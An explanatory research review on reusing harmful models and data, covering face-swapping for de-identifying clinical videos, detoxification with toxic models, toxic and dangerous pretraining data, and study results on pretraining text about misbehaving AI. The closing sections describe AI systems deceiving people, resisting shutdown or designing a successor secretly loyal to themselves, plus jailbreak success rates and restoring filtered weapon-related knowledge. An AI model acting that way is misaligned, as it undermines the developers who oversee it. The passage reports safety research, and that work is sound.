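Many face-swapping programs train one encoder on two people's faces to compress each picture into a short code. They train a separate decoder for each person to draw that person's face from the code. Because both people share the encoder, the code comes to represent features they have in common, such as expression and head direction. If one of the two people is a patient, the program can encode the patient's face and use the other person's decoder to draw the other person's face with the patient's expression.

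In an early medical test, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2020) swapped faces in videos of Parkinson's disease examinations (*Deepfakes for Medical Video De-Identification*). The positions of key points on the body stayed almost the same, which matters because doctors judge the disease partly by movement. But *Practical Digital Disguises* (Wilson, Shic and colleagues, 2022) reports that Zhu's team discarded blurry faces and those the software could not detect. Wilson's team used more difficult material in their own study, 22 recordings of autism assessments in which children aged 5 to 16 turned away, spun in their chairs or ran around.

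Wilson and colleagues used DeepFaceLab, a popular open-source face-swapping program, but trained new weights on their own videos, so they reused a technique with a bad reputation rather than a model trained to do harm. Three face-recognition programs picked the right child as the best match in 39% to 69% of the original frames and in 16% to 28% of the swapped ones. A heavy blur brought the rate close to zero.

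The protection was weak against anyone who already knew the child was one of a small group. The right child was still among the ten best matches out of 22 in 74% to 87% of swapped frames, compared with 78% to 93% of original frames. In a separate set of videos with 1,000 possible people, the best match was right less than 4% of the time after a swap.

The swaps also lost information that clinicians need. When software could detect a gaze direction after the swap, that direction matched the original 69% of the time, and expressions matched in only 41% of frames. Even a light blur did worse, with expressions matching in 27% of frames and no detectable gaze. The software also found a gaze direction in 54% of the swapped frames but only 38% of the originals. The swap may therefore have invented a gaze direction where the child's eyes were hard to see, which is a concern because unusual gaze is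 one of the signs clinicians look for when they assess autism.

*SafeTriage* (Cai, Ni and colleagues, 2025) reused a public motion-transfer model without changing its weights. The model animates a still picture of one face with the movements of another. The researchers used it to put the facial movements of 113 suspected stroke patients onto faces of people who do not exist.

At first the transfer worked badly because the model had learned mostly from healthy people and failed to reproduce the uneven faces that can indicate a stroke. Cai and colleagues fixed much of this without retraining the model. They used an image generator to create a still face with the same head position and unevenness as the patient's, and gave this image to the motion-transfer model as its starting picture.

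They checked the results with a stroke detector, measuring how often it ranked a random stroke patient above a random patient without a stroke (0.5 is guessing). A detector trained on real videos scored 0.69 on real videos, 0.55 on synthetic videos made without the matched faces, and 0.64 on those made with them. A detector trained on the synthetic videos scored 0.68 on real ones, almost as high as the one trained on real videos. But the detector was weak to begin with. It was right for 62% of patients in a group where 58% had had a stroke, so matching its performance does not prove that the synthetic videos preserved the subtler signs.

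The medical evaluation was also limited. A clinician reviewed only the 38 of 113 videos that all four raters had found very realistic, and judged that 76% of them preserved the diagnostic signs. The privacy result was better. A face-recognition program's similarity scores between real and synthetic frames fell below its threshold for treating two faces as the same person.

Tools designed for medicine may work as well as face swapping, or better. *A digital mask to safeguard patient privacy* (2022) describes one that rebuilds the face in three dimensions and removes identifying features. Diagnoses of several eye conditions from the masked videos agreed closely with those from the originals. For movement disorders, a blur may be enough. In *Open video data sharing in developmental science and clinical practice* (2023), blurring infants' faces did not make human assessors or AI less accurate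 at detecting neurological problems from the infants' movements. Bajpai and Aravamuthan (2026) have since automated face blurring for clinic videos in *SecurePose* and tested it on recordings of 116 children with cerebral palsy walking. Face swapping has a clear advantage over these simpler methods only when the doctor needs to see the patient's face move.

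## How can a toxic model be used to make another model less toxic?

HateBERT and Grover's detector are useful directly, but a harmful model can also help without anyone using the text it writes. Researchers compare a toxic model with an ordinary one and use the difference to make the ordinary one less toxic. In this research, toxic text means insults, threats, hate speech and similar abuse, and researchers usually measure toxicity with an automatic classifier.

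Ordinary language models learn from the web and sometimes continue a harmless sentence with abuse. Two methods that use a toxic model to correct this did better in their first tests than further training on clean text. One subtracts the effect of toxic training from the ordinary model's weights, and the other corrects that model's choice of each word as it writes.

### Subtracting the toxic training

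Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, began by making a model worse. They fine-tuned a copy of it on toxic comments and calculated how much each weight had changed. The full list of changes is called a task vector:

τ = θ_toxic − θ_original

Here θ stands for all the weights of a model. Adding τ to the original weights would produce the toxic model, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of it, λ, instead:

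θ_new = θ_original − λτ

Suppose a model has only two weights, 1.0 and 2.0, and toxic fine-tuning changes them to 1.4 and 1.9. The task vector is (0.4, −0.1). If λ is 0.5, the new weights are 1.0 − 0.2 and 2.0 + 0.05, or (0.8, 2.05). Each weight has moved half as far as the toxic training moved it, in the opposite direction. If the toxic training used an adapter, the adapter's correction BA is already the task vector, so a developer can subtract it directly.

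Performance on a new task usually improves steadily as the weights move in a straight line from the original model to the fine-tuned one, even though a network's behaviour does not generally change in proportion to its weights. Ilharco and colleagues found that performance on the task gets worse when the weights move the opposite way from the original, as they do when a task vector is subtracted. They also found that, in image models, task vectors for different tasks are usually almost at right angles to one another, which may be why subtracting one does little damage to the model's other abilities.

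The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Large. Each version of the model wrote 1,000 texts after an opening phrase chosen to provoke toxic replies. They also measured perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones. They used the largest λ that kept perplexity within 0.5 of the original model's.

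| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Original minus a multiple of the task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

A random change of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the effect depends on the direction of the change. Ilharco and colleagues also tried training the original model to predict toxic comments as badly as possible, which requires toxic text but no toxic model. The resulting model wrote nothing that the classifier flagged as toxic, but its perplexity rose above ten billion, which means it could no longer predict language.

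The fall from 48 toxic texts to 8 is too large to be chance. The advantage over non-toxic fine-tuning is less certain, since the two methods differed by only ten texts in a thousand. The method also worked less well on smaller models. On GPT-2 Small, subtraction reduced toxic outputs from 3.7% to 2.5%, but a random change reduced them to 3.2%, so much of that improvement may be noise.

Subtraction can remove abilities as well as tendencies. In an image model, subtraction cut average accuracy on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs, from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on a general object-recognition test fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

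The method works best when fine-tuning has greatly changed the model's performance. If a model already shows the unwanted behaviour strongly, further training in that behaviour changes little, so the task vector is a poor guide to reducing it. Both models must have the same architecture, and in these experiments they always shared the same starting weights. A developer could therefore try subtracting GPT-4chan's task vector from GPT-J, but not from a model with a different architecture.

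### Correcting each word

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, left the original weights alone. Their method runs three models side by side: the base model that people want to use, a clean model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments, and a toxic model fine-tuned on toxic ones. At each step, every model gives each possible next token a score. The method combines the scores and turns them into probabilities:

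P(next token) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z is the base model's score, z⁺ the clean model's and z⁻ the toxic model's, and α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the text so far is "Our new neighbours are", only three words can follow, and α is 2, the value Liu and colleagues used for toxicity. With invented scores, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Base | Clean | Toxic | Corrected score | Probability before | Probability after |
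|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 + 2(1.5 − 2.5) = 0.0 | 58% | 9% |
| friendly | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 2(1.5 − 1.0) = 2.0 | 21% | 67% |
| retired | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 + 2(1.0 − 1.0) = 1.0 | 21% | 24% |

Kilcher's proposed detector also compared the probabilities that two models give to the same text. DExperts makes a similar comparison as it generates text.

The clean and toxic models learned from the same collection of online comments, so traits they share, such as an informal style, largely cancel out when the method subtracts one score from the other. Before applying this correction, the method discards any token to which the base model assigns a very low probability, in order to keep the text sensible.

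Liu and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue each of 10,000 harmless openings 25 times and counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. They also measured the perplexity of the continuations under a larger model, so perplexity in this table shows how fluent the output was.

| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
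| Clean model alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 corrected with the toxic model only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 corrected with both models | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the toxic model, while adding the clean one made the text much more fluent. But a clean model may be able to do more than the table shows, because using it alone is the same as correcting GPT-2 with it at a strength of 1, and the other corrections used a strength of 2.

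Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging the corrected text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10 percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic. They compared single continuations, most of which were probably harmless anyway, whereas the automatic measure counted an opening as toxic if any of its 25 continuations was toxic.

Steering a model away from a bad example is not always enough. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 continue gloomy openings cheerfully. It succeeded 4% of the time when they only steered it away from a model trained on negative film reviews, and 36% of the time when they also steered it towards a model trained on positive ones. Avoiding toxicity is easier, presumably because most alternatives to a toxic word are acceptable, while many alternatives to a gloomy word are only neutral.

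DExperts works without access to the base model's weights. Liu and colleagues used it on a version of GPT-3 available to them only through OpenAI's online service, which gave them the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. The models must divide text into the same tokens, or their scores will not correspond.

The main practical drawback is speed. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-2 Small with the toxic and clean models that Liu's team had published. Toxic outputs fell from 4.2% to zero, but each text took about 2 seconds to generate instead of 0.2. Running three models should take roughly three times as long as running one, so a more efficient program could probably reduce this tenfold slowdown.

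Surana and colleagues also tried openings designed to draw out prejudice without slurs, and 1.5% of the continuations were toxic. They conclude that DExperts is weaker against subtle hate speech, which is plausible because the toxic model learned mainly from open abuse. But they did not report how GPT-2 does on the same openings without DExperts, so the result does not show how much DExperts helped.

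### Why plain subtraction can damage useful skills

Later tests on larger models were less favourable to subtraction. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, compared it with the toxic-model-only version of DExperts, making a separate toxic copy of each model they wanted to correct. They adjusted the strength of each method to reduce toxicity as far as possible without making the text much less fluent. The figures are again the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25:

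| Model | No correction | Subtraction | DExperts, toxic model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 60% | 52% | 30% |
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 58% | 45% |

The limit on fluency explains much of the poor result for subtraction. With λ at only 0.14, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B's output rose from under 9 to 73, and Falcon-7B's rose from 11 to 276. OPT-6.7B lost much less fluency at the same λ, and subtraction reduced its chance of a toxic continuation from 78% to 58%.

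*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this kind of damage. A model fine-tuned on toxic text learns toxicity, but it may also get better at following instructions or completing sentences, as models fine-tuned on harmless text do. Its task vector then shares a component with theirs, and subtracting the whole vector removes useful skills along with the toxicity.

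They solve this by removing the shared component from the task vector before subtracting it. In the two-weight example, suppose that other kinds of fine-tuning also change the first weight but not the second. The toxic vector (0.4, −0.1) then splits into a shared part, (0.4, 0), and a unique part, (0, −0.1). Subtracting half of the unique part gives (1.0, 2.05), so the first weight, which the useful skills depend on, does not change.

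In a real model, the changes to each layer form a large table of numbers, W. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the directions in which W can change the layer's output. From these directions, Damirchi and colleagues build a projection, P, which keeps the part of any vector that lies along them and discards the rest. They then apply the projections for two task vectors one after the other:

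P₁P₂z = z if both task vectors use direction z

A direction that only one of them uses shrinks, in the extreme case to nothing. Since two real task vectors never line up perfectly, the researchers count a direction as shared if it keeps more than 85% of its length. They project the toxic changes onto the shared directions and take the result away:

W_unique = W_toxic − P_shared W_toxic

Finally, they subtract a multiple of W_unique from the original weights. To find the shared directions for Llama-2-7B, they used seven other fine-tuned versions from Hugging Face, trained on material such as physics books and general instructions. They measured toxicity using prompts from ToxiGen, which focuses on subtle prejudice, and RealToxicityPrompts, which comes from ordinary web text. The skills score is the average of four tests covering mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and question answering.

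| Version of Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole task vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Only the unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2–34.7 |

Plain subtraction removed about two thirds of the toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, but it also lowered skill by 4.4 points. Damirchi and colleagues say that it fails to reduce toxicity effectively, which is true only on ToxiGen. Subtracting only the unique part did better on all three measures.

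Two further experiments support their explanation. Skills declined more slowly when the researchers used more fine-tuned models to identify the shared component. When they set the threshold too high, so that some shared directions counted as unique, skills fell sharply. The skills test is not very sensitive, though, because Llama-2-7B had little mathematical ability to lose. It answered only 14.6% of the mathematics questions correctly to begin with.

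Before Damirchi's team, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) separated the useful part of a task vector from the harmful part in *Ethos*. They used directions taken from the original model's weights, and also reported better results than plain subtraction. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem without using a toxic model. They compared GPT-2's internal activity on toxic and harmless sentences, then removed from its weights the directions in which the two differed most. This reduced toxicity from 48% to 27%. When they left out only the step that protects very common words, toxicity fell to 10%, but the model wrote nonsense.

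### Passing the correction on as text

Both methods normally need a new toxic model for each family of models. Lu and colleagues found a way to use one toxic model to correct many others. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, then generated text that the original found much more probable than the toxic copy did:

s(x) = log p_original(x) − log p_toxic(x)

They fine-tuned other models on texts with high scores. Using a standard approximation, Lu and colleagues show that

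s(x) ≈ −τ · ∇log p_original(x)

The last term is the direction in which training on text x would move the original model's weights, so a high score means that training on x moves them roughly opposite to the toxic task vector. For GPT-2, training on high-scoring text has roughly the same effect as subtracting the vector. The approximation does not cover models with other architectures, so whether the text would work on them had to be tested.

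The method cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 58% to 29% for Llama-2-7B and from 60% to 33% for Falcon-7B. As a control, Lu and colleagues trained the same models on text that GPT-2 had written without any comparison with the toxic copy. This left Llama-2-7B at 57%, so nearly all of its improvement depended on the toxic model. Falcon-7B fell to 46%, so about half of its improvement came simply from training on GPT-2's text.

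Llama-2-7B's score on a test of general knowledge also dropped, from 41.7% to 36.3%. Training on the control text lowered it to 37.8%, which suggests that most of the loss came from training on the output of an older, weaker model. With a lower learning rate, which changes the weights less at each step, Llama-2-7B's chance of a toxic continuation fell only to 55%.

### Why the toxic model has to stay toxic

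All three methods depend on the difference between a toxic model and another model. If someone first cleaned the toxic model until it matched the original, the task vector would be zero. If its scores matched the clean model's, z⁺ − z⁻ would be zero and DExperts would have no effect. Making the toxic model safer to keep would therefore make it less useful for detoxifying other models.

Some alternatives need examples of toxic text but no toxic model. Wang et al. (2025) edited a small share of a model's weights in *Model Surgery*, reducing toxicity by up to 90% on RealToxicityPrompts and 49% on ToxiGen. In Damirchi and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2-7B, that method preserved skills slightly better than theirs but did slightly worse on ToxiGen. Other methods steer a model's internal activity while it runs. *CausalDetox* (2026) did this with the newer Llama-3-8B, whose score on school mathematics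 fell only from 51.4% to 48.4%. The tests of subtraction and DExperts described here used no model newer than Llama 2, from 2023, so it is unclear whether a toxic model would still offer an advantage today.

A developer who wants a toxic model can train one with little data and computing time. Liu and colleagues trained a toxic model and a clean one on about 650 comments each, which took about three minutes on a single graphics processor. Used together, the two models reduced GPT-2's toxicity about as much as the best earlier method. This weakens the case for preserving someone else's toxic model, especially for subtraction, where an existing model helps only if it started from the same weights as the model being detoxified.

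The methods also differ in how long anyone must keep the toxic model. A developer can delete it after subtracting the task vector or generating the corrective text. DExperts uses it every time the corrected model generates text, so anyone who runs the system must store a working model that generates abuse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their technique to produce hateful text, and their toxic model was still available for Surana and colleagues to download years later. A complete ban on possessing such models would rule out all three methods, but a rule that allowed brief possession for research would rule out only the everyday use of DExperts.

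## Does harmful training data make a model more or less capable?

Task-vector subtraction and DExperts keep the toxic training in a separate model. A developer could instead leave toxic text in the main model's training data, although most developers try to remove it. Beam's developers, for example, filtered out explicit material and unneeded personal data before pre-training and plan to add filters for other specific harms (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

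The effect of this filtering depends on what it removes. Training on a moderate amount of hateful text seems to have little effect on a model's general ability, but it helps the model recognise hate and can make its own hateful output easier to suppress. Removing text about a dangerous technical subject makes the model much less able to help with it.

### What toxicity filters cost

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion weights each, changing the training data each time. For the toxicity experiments, they scored every document with Perspective API, an automatic classifier for abusive comments, and removed those above or below a chosen score. The table compares models trained on filtered versions of C4, a large collection of web pages, with a model trained on all of it.

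| Text removed from C4 | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic 14% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic 39% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic 8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The filters made the models write much less abuse, as developers want. But they also made the models worse at detecting abuse, even though Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned all of them on the same labelled examples before testing. Most of the loss came from DynaHate, a collection of examples designed to fool classifiers. Under the strictest filter, the score on DynaHate's hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

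Some of this damage may be unrelated to toxicity. The strictest filter removed 39% of the text, and models usually learn less from less text. Toxic documents also scored higher than harmless ones on an automatic measure of writing quality, partly because books often contain strong language, so the filter removed good writing along with abuse. Still, removing the least toxic 8% improved both detection and question answering, which a shortage of text cannot explain.

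### Why a rare concept is hard to isolate

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues proposed and tested a reason why toxic text might help. A language model often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. The further the activity lies in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. But the model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and some overlap.

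Li and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity they call entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, then

entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Its absolute value is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. Suppose the directions for toxicity and sport have a cosine of 0.8. Pushing the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from sport, and the model may write strangely about football. With a cosine of 0.3, the side effect would be 3 units.

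To see how entanglement depends on training data, Li and colleagues built a tiny transformer whose internal activity had only four dimensions. It had to learn 12 different sequences, four from each of three artificial sources. Even the best possible arrangement of 12 directions in four dimensions leaves some pair with a cosine of at least

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43

Typical entanglement in the trained models was about 0.8. The researchers then made one source rarer than the others and trained ten models at each level of rarity. When the source was very rare, its sequences were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added data from that source, its entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other sequences.

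A likely reason is that training reduces the model's total error, and mistakes on a rare pattern add little to that total. So a rare pattern can share a direction with a common one without raising the error much. Abuse is rare in filtered web text, so a model trained on such text might represent toxicity in a direction shared with a more common pattern.

### Adding 4chan posts from the start

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, from scratch. They used the same clean text for every version, about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from the /pol/ dataset that Kilcher had used for GPT-4chan, raising the posts' share from 0 to 25% in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained two models on each mixture. Because the amount of clean text never changed, differences between the models could not be due to some having less of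 it.

Adding 4chan text to the training data barely changed general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. These scores are all low, since guessing would score 25%. The average over eight other tests was 51% or 52% for every mixture. Yotsuba did worse than its base model on most tests, but it was trained on /pol/ posts after pre-training, without billions of tokens of ordinary text mixed in.

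Models trained on more of the 4chan text were better at one task, identifying whether a given text was toxic.

Li and colleagues also looked for this improvement inside the models. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, components that gather information from earlier parts of the text. For each of the 384 heads in Olmo-1B, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head's activity whether a text is toxic. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one, but the number of heads with very accurate probes also grew, and those heads matter most for steering.

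Accurate probes show that toxicity is easy to read from a model's activity, but not that its direction is less entangled with other directions. Li and colleagues measured that entanglement only in the tiny models.

### Steering the models away from toxicity

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues chose 30 attention heads in which probes detected toxicity well. At each step they shifted the activity x of each head in the non-toxic direction v:

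x_new = x + kv

A larger k gives stronger steering. The researchers tested three strengths on 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets and used Perspective API to score the output from 0 to 100. They also measured loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model's predictions get worse.

| Pre-training text | Steering | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
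| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on ToxiGen than the clean model with strong steering, and it also had lower loss.

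The lowest score, 2.63, came with a large rise in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Strong steering raised perplexity from about 14 to 25 in the 4chan model, but only from about 13 to 18 in the clean one. If lower entanglement were the whole explanation, the same setting should have caused fewer side effects in the 4chan model. Perhaps the setting shifted that model's activity further.

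Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model does much better. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model with medium steering (14.28) and the clean model with strong steering (13.33) score about the same. The probes were trained on ToxiGen texts, so RealToxicityPrompts is probably the more independent test, and the 4chan model has a clear advantage on it only when the steering is weak.

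Preference training gives better evidence for the benefit. This method trains the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more probable. After the same preference training, the clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and 29.67 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.45 and 13.02. The two models' losses were almost the same, at 2.71 and 2.73, so the improvement did not come from damaging the model's language ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers showed much less benefit, with ToxiGen scores of 39.27 and 37.62.

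Toxicity after steering began to rise again once toxic text exceeded 10% of the training data, although it stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, the best share was 15% on ToxiGen and 10% on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment.

They also attacked the models with an automated method that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the model will comply. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean model and 82% to the 4chan model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the two models with strong steering is 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance.

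### What the experiment leaves open

These models were tiny by current standards, and the experiment covered one kind of harm from one website. Li and colleagues, like the HateBERT team, did not train a comparison model on harmless forum text, so the slang and informal writing in the training data may explain part of the effect.

For anyone who wants to reuse a model built for harm, the largest gap in the evidence is how the timing of harmful training data matters. Li and colleagues mixed harmful text with a much larger amount of clean text throughout pre-training, whereas GPT-4chan was trained only on posts from /pol/ in its final stage. Even if a little toxic text during pre-training makes a model easier to correct, a large amount at the end of training might make it harder to correct.

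### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

A model may be able to learn what abuse is without reading it in its original form. For *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rated web text from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They rewrote moderately harmful passages to explain their context and dangers. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into short lessons about why the request was wrong.

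All the models then received the same safety training, which they appeared to learn well, followed by fine-tuning on school mathematics, which often weakens it. The researchers measured how often the models still complied with harmful requests:

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
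| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse than training on all of it. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model never saw harmful material and so did not learn how to respond to it. But rewritten versions of the text worked far better than the originals, which weakens the case for training on raw abuse. For example, a model could learn about lynching just as well from a history lesson as from a forum that celebrates it.

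In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), researchers applied similar rewriting to 4chan itself. They used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 pairs of /pol/ messages, aiming to remove the abuse and keep any useful facts about the world.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when such rewritten material entered training. Some models received it from the start, some after 20% or 60% of pre-training, and some never, so they were trained only on safe text. When text was generated in the usual way, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe before any further training, and those given the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of pre-training were the safest.

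This seems to support Li and colleagues, but the probe results complicate their explanation. Probes separated safe from harmful text best in the models trained on the rewritten material from the start, but those models were not the safest in ordinary use. They were safest only when Sam and colleagues generated text with a special method that drops continuations the model associates with harm. A clear internal representation of harm may therefore be of little use until another method, such as steering, acts on it. The models trained only on safe text were also trained without the refusals and moral lessons, so their poor results do not show that the lack of exposure to harm was the cause.

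### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

Filters work much better for keeping knowledge of a technical subject out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, far more text than Li's team used. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons but were otherwise normal.

Their filter worked in two stages. A quick search first flagged documents with at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents passed this search and were kept. A small language model then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document.

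O'Brien and colleagues tested the models trained on filtered data with biology questions that are related to weapons research but harmless in themselves. Multiple-choice tests of this kind can mislead, since always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time. The researchers therefore also tested the models without showing the answer options. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that version, and their performance on other subjects did not noticeably fall.

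The researchers also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected only by safety methods applied after pre-training did. A determined attacker could train for longer, but would need suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

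The protection failed when the prompt included a passage with the missing information, which the filtered models could then use. Adding a safety method that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous topics helped against this, but no combination of defences held up against both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

Rathi and Radford (2026) removed knowledge more precisely in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve related knowledge of biology. They marked individual medical tokens, instead of deleting whole documents, and either stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens or hid them altogether.

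Filtering individual tokens out of the training data worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. On two medical exams, the models with filtered tokens scored close to guessing, and their written answers to health questions were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's. Their scores on biology and other subjects did not noticeably drop.

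### Recognising a harm and knowing how to do it

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results with those of Li and Maini. They think exposure to harmful text helps with tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. A model can form an insult from words it learned almost anywhere, so deleting the worst examples makes insults harder for it to recognise but does not prevent it from producing them. A laboratory technique, however, depends on exact facts that appear in few documents, and a model that was not trained on those documents cannot easily work the facts out.

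They offer this as a hypothesis, but their tests of Maini's models fit it. The models trained on filtered text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than those trained on unfiltered text, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still get past the filtered models' safeguards.

Rathi and Radford found that models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, which the simplest version of the idea would not predict. Evidently a model can learn to recognise a subject without knowing much about it. Ordinary text mentions illness often enough for a model to tell that a question is medical, even if it cannot answer it. Recognising hate may be harder because the same words can be an attack in one sentence and a report of an attack in another.

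The distinction matters for reuse. A hateful model can still be used to detect hateful content, but if a model has learned how to make a weapon, legitimate researchers and attackers would use the same knowledge, so a developer cannot remove the harmful use and keep the legitimate one.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Descriptions of bad behaviour can affect a model even if they contain no abuse or dangerous facts. Language models are trained on many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or resist being switched off. Tice, Radmard and colleagues investigated whether this material makes models behave the same way in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026).

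The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems facing difficult choices, with the systems behaving badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor that would serve its developers or one secretly loyal to the model itself.

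The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, adding stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%, and adding stories of good behaviour reduced it to 9%. On scenarios unrelated to the artificial stories, the good stories still helped greatly, but the bad ones made no difference. The changes in training data affected the models' dispositions far more than their abilities. After later training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven ability tests, the model without discussion of AI averaged 48%, and the one with good stories averaged 45%.

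After both models received the same later training, the one trained on extra stories of bad behaviour chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be the effect Li and colleagues found, in which early exposure makes a tendency easier to correct. However, they trained only one model of each kind, and the questions tested the models' stated choices, not their actions with real tools.

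When researchers added the stories of bad behaviour only near the end of pre-training, the harm could outlast later training. This timing is closer to that of a model such as GPT-4chan. But tendencies learned late in pre-training may also be fragile. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports attempts to teach good motives at that stage. The effects extended unevenly to behaviour that the training had not demonstrated, and small amounts of conflicting data in later training could override them.

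## Can later training remove what harmful training put in?

A developer who takes over a finished model cannot change its pre-training but can train it further. Realignment is further training meant to restore good behaviour in a model that harmful training has changed. In experiments, a few hundred good examples have often removed nearly all the bad behaviour that standard tests can find. But some of that behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

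Most of this evidence comes from well-behaved chat models that researchers deliberately made harmful with a short round of fine-tuning, so it is weaker evidence about models that learned from harmful material throughout training.

### How insecure code spoiled a chat model

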